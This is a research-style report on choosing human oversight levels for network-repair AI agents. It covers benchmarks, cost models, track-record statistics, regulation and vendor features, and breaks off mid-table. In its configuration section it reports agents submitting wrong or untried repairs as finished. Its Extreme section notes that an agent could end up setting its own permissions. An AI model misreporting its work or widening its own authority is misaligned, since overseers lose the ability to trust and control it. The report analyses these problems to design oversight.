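The approval-gate calculations assumed that 2% of an agent's proposals were harmful. Researchers have started to measure how often agents make mistakes, using emulated or simulated networks where a wrong command harms nobody. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents diagnose faults. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they can configure several routers to meet a stated goal. *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) tests how well they repair faulty configurations. *NetArena* (2025) covers a mix of planning, routing and access-policy tasks.

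| Test | Tasks | Model | Success | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 150 faults, each model run twice | GPT-5 | Noticed 89.0%, located 68.7%, found the root cause of 55.3% | Not tested, as the agent made no repairs |
| Liu and colleagues | 480 configuration tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Completed 85.2% | Only partly tested |
| Asadli and colleagues | 231 faulty configurations | GPT-5 mini | Fix score of 41% to 49% | Regression score of 1.3% to 4.4% |
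| *NetArena* | 9,250 queries | Several tasks combined | 44% correct | 35% safe |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the tasks and scoring methods differ.

### Diagnosis

GPT-5 noticed faults much more often than it found their root cause. If it had tried to repair every fault it noticed, and had never named the right cause of a fault it missed, 38% of its repairs would have addressed the wrong cause ((89.0 − 55.3) / 89.0). Many of these repairs would have been useless rather than harmful, but the share is still far above 2%.

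GPT-5 located 97% of failed links but only 58% of faults in which something was overloaded or short of resources. When the symptoms were indirect, Wang and colleagues found that the agent often settled for a vague explanation such as "link unstable", even though the evidence pointed to a deeper cause. The missing VLAN on the third floor has a fairly clear symptom, so an agent would probably do better on it than on the average fault.

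As the average network size grew from 11 to 101 devices, the agents still detected about as many faults but located fewer of them. A trial on one office floor may therefore overstate how well an agent will work across a campus.

Only 0.7% of GPT-5's tool calls failed, mostly because of small parameter errors. Earlier studies had found many calls to tools that did not exist, and Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to well-documented tools with a fixed format. This supports giving an agent a catalogue of actions, although a valid call can still target the wrong switch.

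Agents built for one network can do much better than the general ones in this test. Wang and colleagues cite BiAn, a system for Alibaba Cloud's engineers that identified the faulty device with 95.5% accuracy across 357 incidents. It drew on the company's past incidents, and the engineers then decided what to do.

### Configuration and repair

Liu and colleagues tested agents on tasks closer to an engineer's daily work. The agents could read and change configurations, run diagnostic commands, wait, and submit the result, with at most 20 steps per task. Hidden tests then checked how the network behaved. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 96.1% of the checks on average but completed only 85.2% of the tasks, because a single failed check fails the task. If failures were independent, it would complete five such tasks in a row only 45% of the time (0.852⁵).

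The study also found that agents sometimes submit wrong repairs as finished. DeepSeek V4 Pro submitted its work in 76.4% of runs, and about 4% of those submissions were wrong. Qwen3-32B is a smaller model that companies can run on their own computers. Even in "thinking" mode, where it reasons at length before acting, about half of its submissions that followed an attempted change were wrong. A company that chooses a small model to keep its network data private therefore has even more reason to test each repair with separate software.

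In the other 23.5% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro reached the 20-step limit without submitting anything. About half of these runs left a working configuration, and the rest failed at least one check. On a live network, software that cuts off an agent after 20 steps would also have to undo its unfinished changes.

More reasoning didn't always help. With thinking on, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed only 73.8% of the tasks. In 7.9% of runs it submitted without trying any changes. Sometimes it had sent several actions at once, which the interface did not allow, and it submitted the task after the error message. A company should therefore repeat its tests after changing a model's settings, even if the new setting sounds like an improvement.

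The success rates may be too high because the tests checked for unwanted effects only where the task explicitly prohibited them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a configuration can pass every test and still break connections elsewhere.

Asadli and colleagues measured such damage directly. They used networks with up to 754 devices and 200,000 lines of configuration, and compared what each network was required to do with what it did after the repair. They counted all requirements that the network violated before or after the repair. The fix score is the share of these that the agent restored, and the regression score is the share that the repair newly broke. In GPT-5 mini's best setting, the agent fixed about 49% of these requirements, left 50% violated and newly broke 1%.

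In a separate comparison, the researchers let the agent check its draft repairs with the configuration-analysis tool Batfish. GPT-5 mini's regression score fell from 4.4% to 1.3%, but its fix score also fell, from 45.2% to 40.8%. They suspect that the checks made the agent more cautious. On a live network, fewer regressions are usually worth fewer fixes, since an engineer can still repair what the agent left alone. The researchers also recommend human approval for high-risk changes.

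The scenarios came from *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026), which found that models without these tools often propose partial or unsafe repairs, especially in large networks. The results from *NetArena* are consistent with this. If its 44% for correctness and 35% for safety refer to the same queries, at least 9% of the queries had a correct result but an unsafe action, which a check of the end result alone would have missed.

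None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, so current agents may do considerably better. The tests also include many faults harder than a missing VLAN. A company can't take its value of p from them and would have to measure it on its own network's typical faults. Still, the tests make 2% look optimistic for an agent that is free to attempt any repair.

### Damage that builds up over many edits

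Most of these tests start each task with a fresh network, but a real configuration keeps the results of every earlier change, including mistakes that nobody noticed. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) of Microsoft Research studied how such mistakes accumulate. They tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes, music notation and computer code.

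Researchers gave each model a series of paired edits. For example, a model might split an account book into separate files by type of expense, then merge them in order of date. A perfect model would restore the original document after each pair. After 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost an average of 25% by the researchers' measure of similarity, and the average loss across all models was 50%.

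About 80% of the losses came from a few bad edits that each lowered the score by at least 10 percentage points, while the models handled many other edits almost perfectly. Early scores were a poor guide to later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits (91.5% and 91.1%), but after 20 they scored 48.3% and 64.1%. At Rogers, too, the first five phases went well and gave little warning of what came later.

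A network agent usually changes only part of a configuration. When it adds VLAN 30, it sends one line to the switch, and the switch keeps the rest of its configuration. In the Microsoft experiment, the models usually had to write out the whole document again, and many tasks required them to reorganise it. Network configurations also have a strict structure, and the models did best on structured text such as Python code, which most of them preserved almost perfectly. The 25% therefore doesn't estimate how much of a switch's configuration an agent would ruin.

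The result is more relevant to agents that edit stored configuration files, which a script then applies to the switches. An agent that rewrites such a file to change one line could drop another line without anyone noticing. Long files make this more likely. GPT-5.4 ended at 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) but at 59.9% on documents ten times as long. Four GPT models scored 6 points lower on average when they had tools to read and write files and run code, although Laban and colleagues point out that their set-up was basic.

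The remedy for network files is fairly simple. The agent should submit only the lines it wants to change, and ordinary software should insert them. Each night, the same software can compare the whole file with the previous night's copy and list every difference that isn't part of an approved or permitted change. A line the agent dropped by accident would be on the list the next morning, when the last good copy is only a day old.

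## Choosing a level for each kind of action

The right level of oversight depends on how much harm a mistake or a delay would do, which varies with the kind of action, so a company can't choose a level from the error rates in these tests alone. An agent that gets one repair in fifty wrong does little harm if it is restarting single access points, but a great deal if it is changing the link that joins a building to the rest of the network.

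### One agent, several levels

Any single level of oversight works badly when applied to the whole agent. If the company requires approval for everything because some firewall changes are dangerous, every floor repair has to wait, and reviewers have to spot the dangerous proposals among dozens of harmless ones. Anthropic's testers caught the fewest dangerous commands under much the same conditions. If the company lets the agent act freely because most of its repairs are harmless, nobody reviews the firewall changes either.

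Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, reached a similar view of whole organisations. They interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as telecoms, banking and aviation about generative AI in software engineering. Two of the researchers had previously published a five-level ladder of AI maturity, but the team now thinks a single ladder hides more than it reveals. In their view, higher levels of autonomy are not inherently better, and an agent's authority should match the safeguards around it, since too much creates risk and too little creates needless friction. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test, and none of it is specific to networks.

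The definition of a kind of action has to include its target. The command that adds VLAN 30 is the same on a floor uplink and on the building's main link, but leaving out the word "add" affects 60 people on the first and 400 on the second. The definition also has to include the total number of actions allowed. Otherwise, an agent that may restart any access point could restart all sixty in a building, one after another, without exceeding its permission.

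Blast radius and reversibility determine how much harm a mistake does. The time available determines how much harm comes from waiting for a person. Frequency matters because writing limits is worth the work for a repair made 500 times a year but not for one made twice, and because frequent requests tire reviewers. How well software can check the result also matters, because a test can confirm that laptops receive addresses but not that the company wants a supplier to reach its database. Finally, the agent, the reviewer and the automatic checks are all more likely to be wrong about a new kind of fault.

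### What each level costs

These factors can go into a rough cost per proposal for each level:

approval = review time + delay + p(1 − d) × H

supervision = monitoring time + p × H

limits set in advance = design time / N + p × m × H′

As before, p is the share of harmful proposals, d is the share of those the reviewer catches, and H is the harm one bad change does before somebody reverses it. H′ is the same harm when nobody is watching, and it usually lasts longer. N is the number of times the agent will use the limits before the team has to rewrite them, and m is the share of harmful changes the automatic checks miss.

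The two examples are the missing VLAN on one floor's uplink and a change to the routing policy on a border router. A border router connects the company to its internet providers, and its routing policy determines which routes it accepts from them and announces to them. A mistake there can take the whole company offline. All the inputs below are invented. Losses are in minutes, and a minute of an engineer's time counts the same as a minute without service for one user.

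| Invented input | VLAN 30 on one uplink | Routing policy on a border router |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposals (p) | 2% | 5% |
| Caught by the reviewer (d) | 50% | 60% |
| Review time | 4 | 120 (two engineers for an hour) |
| Delay | 15 × 60 people = 900 | 0 (a planned change) |
| Monitoring time | 2 | 30 |
| Harm before reversal (H) | 12 × 60 people = 720 | 30 × 4,000 people = 120,000 |
| Harm if nobody is watching (H′) | 40 × 60 people = 2,400 | 60 × 4,000 people = 240,000 |
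| Design time per use | 3,000 / 500 = 6 | 6,000 / 20 = 300 |
| Missed by automatic checks (m) | 20% | 50% |

The costs per proposal are then:

| Level | VLAN 30 on one uplink | Routing policy on a border router |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 4 + 900 + 7 = 911 | 120 + 0 + 2,400 = 2,520 |
| Supervision | 2 + 14 = 16 | 30 + 6,000 = 6,030 |
| Limits set in advance | 6 + 10 = 16 | 300 + 6,000 = 6,300 |

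For the VLAN repair, approval takes by far the most time, almost all of it delay. If the VLAN is for staff who move in next week, nobody is waiting, and approval takes only 11 minutes, slightly less than the other two levels. That advantage disappears if the reviewer catches 20% of the harmful proposals instead of 50%. The choice between supervision and limits depends mostly on how often the repair is needed. With 50 repairs instead of 500, the design time for limits rises to 60 minutes per repair, and supervision clearly takes less time.

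For the border router, approval normally loses the fewest person-minutes because a mistake affects 4,000 people and nobody is waiting for the change. It saves 3,510 person-minutes compared with supervision, but in an emergency, when the whole company is already offline, 53 seconds of waiting cancels that saving and a longer wait makes approval worse than supervision. A wrong change also does less harm then, since people have no connection left to lose, but it can still make the fault harder to find, as several recent changes did at Rogers.

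Better automatic checks would also change the choice of oversight level for the router. If they missed fewer than about 18% of harmful changes, limits set in advance would cost less than approval. Few companies could show that their checks are this good for a change they make only 20 times.

A company can also combine levels. Suppose the automatic checks examine the routing change before the two engineers do. If the checks and the engineers make independent mistakes, the expected loss falls to 120 + 300 + 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 120,000 = 1,620 minutes. But engineers who see that the software has passed a change may look at it less carefully. If their catch rate drops from 60% to 20%, the expected loss rises to 2,820 minutes, more than with approval alone. The engineers should therefore record their own view before they see the result of the checks.

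These figures are averages, and a company may not be able to bear the worst case even if the average looks good. 1Finity, a network equipment vendor, suggests asking how much damage an agent can do before a human intervenes, and how to undo it. It makes sense to ask this before calculating anything. If customer data could leak and nobody could get it back, the action needs approval or a hard limit, even if the average cost favors less oversight.

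### Four more actions

| Action | If the agent is wrong | If it waits an hour | What software can check | Sensible starting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart an access point | A few people lose Wi-Fi for some minutes | A few people have poor Wi-Fi | Whether laptops reconnect | Above the loop, one access point per area at a time |
| Isolate an infected laptop | One person can't work until somebody releases it | The infection may spread | Whether the laptop is cut off, but not whether it was infected | Over the loop, with a cap |
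| Open a firewall rule | Outsiders may reach data, and closing the rule doesn't bring the data back | Usually, a project is late | Which traffic would pass, but not whether anyone should allow it | In the loop |
| Upgrade core switches | Whole buildings can lose service, and going back to the old software is slow | Usually nothing | Whether the switches work today; some software faults appear weeks later | In the loop, then one switch at a time under supervision |

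Isolating a laptop means moving it to a quarantine segment, where it can't reach other machines. For most changes, an approval gate that blocks the action when nobody answers is the cautious choice, but with isolation it leaves an infected laptop connected.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a user loses 60 minutes of work when a laptop is wrongly isolated, and the company loses 100,000 minutes when an infection spreads. If the chance of spreading grows by one percentage point a minute, a 15-minute wait for approval adds an average of 15,000 minutes of lost work for each real infection. Isolating at once is then better even if only one alarm in 250 is real.

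The calculation treats each alarm as separate. If a faulty update to the detection software flags 3,000 healthy laptops in one morning, the agent will follow its rule, isolate them all and shut down the company. An attacker who can make laptops look infected could cause the same shutdown on purpose. The agent needs a cap, such as ten laptops an hour, after which it calls a person. A real outbreak can also reach that cap, so somebody has to answer the call within minutes. Servers need a different rule, because wrongly isolating one can stop work for everybody who uses it. The agent should never isolate the machines that engineers would use to release the others.

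One job may need more than one level of oversight, as the core switch upgrade does. Nobody is waiting for the upgrade, so people can take a week to approve it and its schedule, unless the new software fixes a security hole that attackers already use. Once the upgrade starts, an engineer should watch each switch come back online before the agent begins the next.

### Promotion by track record

Most advice on agents is to start by requiring human approval and relax that requirement later. 1Finity recommends that agents first propose plans for approval and gain authority "as trust is earned", but this doesn't specify how many good changes are enough to earn that trust.

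Suppose the agent's true rate of harmful changes is f. The chance that n changes in a row all go well is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the highest f that would still produce such a record at least 5% of the time, so

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is about −f, and therefore

f ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30 successes and no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 10%. After 300, the record supports a claim that the rate is below 1%, and after 3,000, below 0.1%. One failure raises the number of changes needed to support the 1% claim from 300 to about 475, and two failures raise it to about 630.

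Frequent actions satisfy the rule sooner. An agent that repairs ten uplinks a month needs two and a half years to reach 300 repairs. Even after 20 changes to the border router without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. Track records therefore provide little evidence about rare, dangerous actions, which is where a company would most like to have it.

An honest count also needs some care:

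- The team should count what the agent proposed, not only what it carried out. If reviewers stopped six harmful proposals out of 300, the record has six failures, although every change that reached the network went well.
- A failure that nobody noticed looks like a success. If the tests never check the phones, 300 successes say nothing about the phones.
- Changes with one cause are not independent. If an old script removes VLAN 30 from forty floors and the agent repairs them all, that is closer to one trial than to forty.

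The rule also assumes that f stays the same, but f often changes. A vendor may replace the model behind the agent, and Liu and colleagues found that even a changed setting can make an agent worse. The network can change too, for example when new switches interpret a command differently. The task may also become harder if engineers, pleased with the agent's work on simple floors, start sending it complicated ones. In all these cases, the 300 successes came from conditions that no longer exist. Rogers' lowered risk rating was misleading for the same reason.

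The rule can miss rare, large failures even if nothing changes. Suppose one VLAN repair in 2,000 cuts off a building with 400 people for four hours. That is 96,000 lost user-minutes, or an average of 48 per repair, which is three times the total time taken up by supervision in the example above. Yet there is an 86% chance that 300 repairs would include no such failure. The agent would need 6,000 successful repairs to show that the rate is below one in 2,000. Because no practical track record can rule out this kind of failure, a company has to guard against it by limiting what the agent can reach.

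A company can collect evidence faster by replaying old faults on a copy of the network, where 300 trials may take one night. The results are good evidence that a new model is no worse than the old one, but weaker evidence of how the agent will do on the live network, because they cover only known faults on a copy.

### Rules for demotion

Promotion can wait for a meeting, but demotion often can't. It makes sense for software to demote the agent automatically and for only a person to promote it. For the VLAN repair, a team could require 100 harmless proposals in a row before the agent moves from approval to supervision, which supports a rate below 3%. It could require 300 more before moving the agent to limits set in advance. The software would return this one action to approval if:

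- the vendor or the company changes the model, its instructions or its tools
- a repair does harm, or a rollback fails
- the switches get new software, or the agent gets a new type of switch
- the limits refuse noticeably more of the agent's proposals than usual
- nobody is available to take the agent's calls

The rule about changed models is the most burdensome. If a vendor updates its model every month and the agent makes ten repairs a month, the agent will never leave approval. As a compromise, the team can replay the old faults on the copy and return the agent to supervision if it passes. The team would then count live repairs from zero before letting the agent work unwatched again.

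Demotion also returns work to people who may be out of practice, the problem Bainbridge described. If a team stopped reviewing VLAN repairs a year ago and gave the reviewers other work, an automatic demotion leaves repairs waiting for review with nobody available to do it. The team has to decide in advance who would review the repairs, or accept that the repairs will stop.

### Where TM Forum's levels fit

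Telecoms operators and vendors already widely use a scale for network autonomy. It comes from TM Forum's *Autonomous Networks whitepaper* (2019), which aimed to give the industry a common classification. The scale rates networks on awareness, analysis, decision, execution and intent, according to Telecoms Tech News. The descriptions in this table follow 1Finity's wording.

| TM Forum level | What happens | Nearest position |
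|---|---|---|
| 0 Manual | People do everything | None, as there is no agent |
| 1 Assisted | Tools help, and people decide and act | None, as the agent makes no changes |
| 2 Partial | The system handles limited cases under defined conditions, with supervision | Over the loop |
| 3 Conditional | The system senses, decides and acts in specific domains, and people step in by exception | Over the loop |
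| 4 High | The system configures and repairs a whole domain with minimal human involvement | Above the loop |
| 5 Full | The network manages itself from end to end | None, as nobody oversees it |

Human-in-the-loop has no clear place in the table, although most companies start there. An agent that diagnoses a fault, drafts the command and carries it out after approval does more than Level 1 describes, but it doesn't act on its own as a Level 2 agent does. The specification from 3GPP, which standardises mobile networks, has a similar gap. It labels some tasks as shared between human and system, but according to iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, which reproduces the text, it doesn't address how they share them. A task in which an engineer must approve each change would get the same label as one in which the engineer can only interrupt.

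Nokia and 1Finity describe Level 3 differently. Nokia describes it as machines assisting humans in making decisions, which sounds like human-in-the-loop. 1Finity describes it as the machine deciding and people stepping in only in exceptional cases, so a vendor that claims Level 3 could mean either.

Level 4 can also leave people with less control than human-above-the-loop oversight does. In the 3GPP rules for handling faults, reproduced in iTecSpec's *Generic autonomous network level*, people at Level 3 specify the control information that guides the system's repairs and judge whether the results meet the intent. At Level 4, the system takes over both tasks in certain scenarios, which could leave a person above the loop with only the choice of goal. According to Telecoms Tech News, the system also sets its own goals at Level 5.

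The scale also rates a network or a domain within it, whereas oversight levels apply to actions. An operator whose radio network repairs itself at Level 4 can still require approval for every firewall rule. A target such as "Level 4 by 2028" therefore doesn't determine whether the agent may change the border router. The levels are useful for comparing how much work different networks do by themselves. An IBM report uses them this way and found that only 6% of communications providers run highly autonomous networks, while 22% are expected to reach Level 4 within three years.

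### The EU AI Act

The cheapest level may offer less oversight than the law or a company's contracts require. In the EU, the AI Act sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, doesn't require a person to approve each action. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it misbehaves and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to override or reverse its output "in any particular situation" and bring it to a halt in a safe state. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Only certain biometric identification systems need two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it.

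For a network agent, supervision with working veto, pause, reversal and revocation controls would fit Article 14 well. The reference to a safe state matters because an agent that stops halfway through a change may leave the network in an unsafe one. Human-above-the-loop oversight would need at least a stop control and somebody able to use it, and a monthly review alone would be hard to reconcile with the article. Gaube and colleagues, writing partly in response to Article 14, warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

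Few agents in company networks will have to meet these requirements, however. The most relevant category is safety components of critical digital infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) sets three conditions for it:

- A member state has designated the organisation that uses the system as a critical entity under a separate EU directive.
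- The organisation uses the system to run critical digital infrastructure, such as cloud services, data centres, internet exchange points or public telecoms networks.
- The system directly protects the physical integrity of that infrastructure, so that its job is to prevent harm to people or damage to property.

The draft's example of a safety component is an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Systems that optimise a network, predict its load or manage trouble tickets fall outside the category, as do systems used only for cybersecurity. By this reading, an agent that repairs VLANs in an insurer's offices or isolates infected laptops isn't a safety component.

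The answer is less certain for a designated telecoms operator. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or performance optimisation. But it also classifies a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, notes that this second criterion can cover systems that at first seem unrelated to safety. The Rogers outage cut off emergency calls, so an agent able to cause such an outage arguably endangers health, even though its only job is to keep traffic flowing. The Commission's chapter on infrastructure, still a draft in November 2026, supports the opposite conclusion because its test is whether a system has a direct protective function.

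Adding an approval gate may not take an agent out of the high-risk category. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), classification under the draft guidance on employment tools depends on a system's actual influence on decisions, so a system can still be high-risk when a human formally makes the final decision. The same reasoning could apply when an engineer approves everything an agent proposes.

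The duties for this category apply from 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that this date is fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) notes that any such systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without a significant change. Vendors often replace an agent's language model, and it is unclear whether this would count as a significant change.

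### Banks and card payments

Financial companies in the EU already face a stricter rule under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers their computer systems. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) sets out the detailed requirements. Its article on change management, reproduced in Advisera's *Article 17*, covers all changes to software, hardware, firmware, systems and security parameters. A bank must verify that each change meets its security requirements and keep those who approve changes independent of those who request and implement them.

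An agent that diagnoses a fault, writes the command and runs it is both requester and implementer, so it can't also be the approver. A second agent from the same team would be a doubtful substitute. However, the article doesn't explicitly require a person to approve every change. A bank could argue that an independent group can approve a class of changes in advance, such as adding three named VLANs to floor uplinks, and that software can then check each change against that approval. IT departments have long handled routine work this way, as "standard changes". The bank would do well to ask its supervisor before relying on this argument. The article has a separate provision for emergency changes, which a bank may approve after making them, so an agent could isolate a laptop at once.

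Card companies impose PCI DSS, the security standard for organisations that handle payment cards, through contracts rather than law. Under requirement 6.5.1 of version 4.0.1, changes to the production systems it covers must have documented approval by authorised parties. Each change also needs a reason, a record of its security impact, a test and a procedure for returning to a secure state. Requirement 1.2.2 applies the same process to changes to network connections and firewall settings. An agent that opened a firewall rule in front of card data without such approval would breach the standard, however cheap and reliable the agent was.

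The standard covers systems that store, process or transmit card data and those that could affect their security. A company can keep most of its office network out of scope by separating it from those systems. The same repair may then need different levels of oversight on different floors. If the third floor houses only staff, the agent can add VLAN 30 to that floor's uplink under the company's own rules. If the ground floor has a shop whose card terminals share the uplink, adding VLAN 30 there may need documented approval first.

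## What network vendors offer and what their customers allow

A company can set different levels of oversight for the same repair on different floors only if its network platform supports it. HPE, Cisco and Extreme Networks all sell platforms with agents for company networks, and they advise customers to start by approving changes themselves and to give the agents more autonomy as their confidence grows. The platforms differ in how much of this a customer can already switch on.

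### HPE: a switch for each action

HPE has two such platforms, Mist (from Juniper) and Aruba Central. In Mist, the Marvis assistant handles some faults in "driver-assist" mode, in which it recommends a repair and leaves the next step to a person. In "self-driving" mode, it makes the repair itself. HPE's *Self-Driving Marvis Actions* lists nine actions that can be self-driving:

| Action | What Marvis does | Initial setting |
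|---|---|---|
| Port stuck | Turns a switch port off and on again, up to three times | On |
| Intermittent WAN connectivity | Does the same to a port that connects a site to its internet provider | On |
| DFS optimisation | Steers access points away from Wi-Fi channels that radar often disturbs | On, and nobody can turn it off |
| Missing VLAN | Adds the VLAN to the access point's switch port | Off |
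| Rogue DHCP server | Shuts the port of a device that hands out network addresses without permission | Off |
| Loop detected | Shuts a port that sends traffic round in a circle | Off |
| Dynamic capacity optimisation | Changes the access points' frequency bands and channel widths | Off |
| Non-compliant access point | Upgrades its software, one access point a day, at a quiet time | Off |
| Non-compliant WAN device | Updates the backup copy of its software, one device a day | Off |

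For six of the nine, the default is human-in-the-loop: Marvis finds the fault and offers a repair, but a person must start it. The two port restarts are human-over-the-loop by default, or human-above-the-loop if nobody checks the dashboard until the end of the month. That default seems reasonable, since restarting a port that already passes no traffic can do little harm.

An administrator can turn on an action for the whole organisation or for one site, and the site's setting takes precedence. A retailer could therefore let Marvis add missing VLANs in its offices but not in its shops. The documentation describes no finer settings, such as a list of permitted switches, permitted hours or a daily limit on actions. HPE's built-in limits won't suit everyone. For example, upgrading one access point a day takes two months in a building with sixty, which is too slow if the new software fixes a security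 flaw.

An administrator can easily turn off a Marvis action, but repairs already under way still finish. Jeff Aaron, a marketing vice president at HPE, says in ChannelE2E's *HPE Advances Agentic AI-Native Networking with New Juniper Mist Innovations* that operators can "approve, monitor, or revert changes", but the documentation for self-driving actions describes no undo button. If Marvis has shut a port because of a loop, an administrator has to remove the cable and turn the port back on. To remove a VLAN that Marvis added, an engineer would presumably have to turn the action off first.

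After a repair, the dashboard shows the fault as "Marvis Self Driven". The status changes to "AI Validated" if the fault doesn't return during a validation period, and to "Open" if it does. HPE doesn't say how long this period is. The check covers only the original fault, so a repair that reconnected laptops but cut off desk phones could, on this description, still count as validated.

The dashboard also graphs self-driven repairs, by default for the past 30 days. HPE displays the details of each action for two months, so a team that wants a track record of several hundred repairs has to download the list regularly. Only administrators with full rights and users who are not assigned to a particular site can open the dashboard, so an engineer who looks after one building may be unable to see what Marvis did there.

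HPE promises more in its announcements than these defaults deliver. In May 2026, it called itself the first and only provider of "fully autonomous" networking of this kind. Mittal Parekh, who works on product marketing at HPE, was more modest in Fierce Network's *HPE targets 'low-hanging fruit' in self-driving networks push*, where he described the faults that HPE chose to target as "low-hanging fruit". The announcements are also an unreliable guide to when features were introduced. HPE presented the autonomous repair of missing VLANs as new in May 2026, but in August 2025 Channel Insider's *HPE Juniper Upgrades Mist AI for Autonomous IT Ops* had already listed VLAN corrections among the repairs that customers could let the system make.

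Aruba Central is harder to assess. HPE (2026) sets out the same path for Mist and Central, in which teams review and approve actions before they enable full automation, but it doesn't list which actions are on by default. HPE's product page for Central describes the multi-agent technology as still "being actively deployed". Customers can't assume that the Mist settings also apply to Central.

### Cisco: five stages, partly in beta

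Cisco's platform is Cloud Control, one console for the company's networking and security products. Cisco uses the name AgenticOps for the way people and agents are meant to work together in it. As Cisco describes the process, a repair goes through five stages:

1. Sense. Agents watch alerts and measurements of users' connections, and group those with a common cause. If 20 access points restart at once, the agent looks at the switch above them instead of opening 20 cases.
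2. Diagnose. The agent checks its explanation against the state of the network. Cisco wants this to catch, for example, an agent that reports a loop and recommends shutting a port when the cabling contains no loop.
3. Remediate. The agent prepares a fix as a workflow, which is a tested automation, and doesn't improvise commands.
4. Validate. Software tries out riskier changes, such as new security policies, on a digital twin.
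5. Deploy. The software makes the change and tests whether users' connections have recovered.

"Remediate" is a confusing name for the third stage, because the network doesn't change until the fifth. Cisco mentions human approval at both stages, so it isn't clear whether an approver sees the twin's result before deciding. Someone approving at the third stage would not yet have that result, which is the best evidence about the change.

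How much authority an agent gets depends on the type of event. In TFiR's *How to Make Agentic Network Operations Trustworthy and Auditable*, Cisco's Joe Vaccaro says that a VLAN mismatch may be simple to fix, but that a customer may want the agent only to diagnose a complicated fault. He also describes how an action moves from approval to autonomy. The agent first shows the cause and the evidence, then offers a repair that the operator can start with one click. The system adds the change and its effect to that action's record, and once the operator trusts the results, they can use a toggle to let the agent handle the same kind of event alone.

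Vaccaro doesn't say how many good results should come before the toggle, or whether "the same kind of event" depends on the device. A toggle meant for floor uplinks might therefore also cover a building's main link. Separate controls for action type, part of the network and time of change would solve this, but Cisco promises those for later, "as these capabilities expand".

One-click repairs also raise the problem of approval prompts that hide consequences. In an example on Cisco's *Agentic Actions* product page, the software recommends changing switch ports "1-13" from "Access to Trunk". An access port normally carries only one VLAN and a trunk port can carry several, so the person approving the change needs to see which VLANs each port would carry.

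Much of this had not reached general release by late November 2026. Cloud Control became generally available on 25 August for customers with US-based infrastructure, according to its release notes (Cisco, 2026), but the agent that finds and runs workflows during an investigation was still in beta then. The notes' feature lists up to 24 November contain no setting for an agent's autonomy, no always-on agents and no digital twin. According to a Network World report reposted on longform.social, Agentic Actions went into beta in June through Meraki, Cisco's cloud-managed product line, and the digital twin was due to enter alpha, an earlier test stage, in July.

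The released product is therefore close to human-in-the-loop by default, because a person chooses or starts the workflow. Customers can still automate a good deal without waiting for the agents. Workflows can run automatically, according to Cisco's documentation (2026), and since 17 November customers who connect Cisco's access-control server have been able to set up automatic quarantine for compromised devices. The release note doesn't mention a limit on how many devices the software may quarantine at once, so customers should ask about this before turning the feature on.

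Vaccaro's example of agents in daily use is Cisco's own IT department, which runs a network of more than 300 sites. The agents post the faults they find to the operations team's chat channel, which is useful but requires no authority to change anything.

### Extreme: one mode released, one announced

Extreme Networks' Agent ONE has two modes. Coworker helps engineers while they work, and Operator is meant to run whether or not they are present.

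Extreme Networks' AI agent Coworker has been available to all customers of the Platform ONE management system since 9 September 2026. According to the company's *Extreme Delivers Industry's First Proactive, Context-Aware AI Agent for Networking* (2026), it watches for unusual behaviour, recommends a fix and shows its reasoning, while people stay "firmly in control". This is human-in-the-loop oversight, but the earlier announcement was less strict. Help Net Security reported that Coworker could recommend or automatically apply a fix for a crowded school Wi-Fi network, and Forrester's *Extreme Connect 2026* also mentions automatic execution in some cases. Extreme's September release doesn't specify those cases or whether customers have to turn on automatic execution.

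Operator was due in the last quarter of 2026. The September release covers only Coworker, so Operator is best treated as a plan. Extreme Networks' *The Operating System for Enterprise Networking* describes how it is supposed to work. In the first conversation, Operator would ask the customer what it may always do and what it must ask about first. The customer would reply in ordinary language, with "no forms" and "no configuration panels", and Operator would set up its own rules from the conversation. It would then react to events, run scheduled tasks and have a summary ready when the staff return. Operator has no default position in the usual sense, because the customer's answers would determine whether people are in, over or above the loop for each kind of action.

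Setting limits this way is convenient, but it needs more explanation than any other part of the design. An engineer who says "fix small problems at night, but ask me about anything serious" leaves the agent to decide what is serious. The agent would set its own permissions unless software outside the language model enforced the rules and the customer could read and correct the resulting list. Extreme promises a verified identity for the agent and a log of every action, but doesn't say whether it provides either of these safeguards.

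Extreme also expects every new frontier model to make Operator more capable "automatically", which would undercut any track record that the customer has collected.

In a separate article, Brendan Bonner of Extreme Networks proposes a ladder for agents in general. The ladder doesn't describe settings in Agent ONE.

| Step | What the agent may do | Evidence needed before the next step |
|---|---|---|
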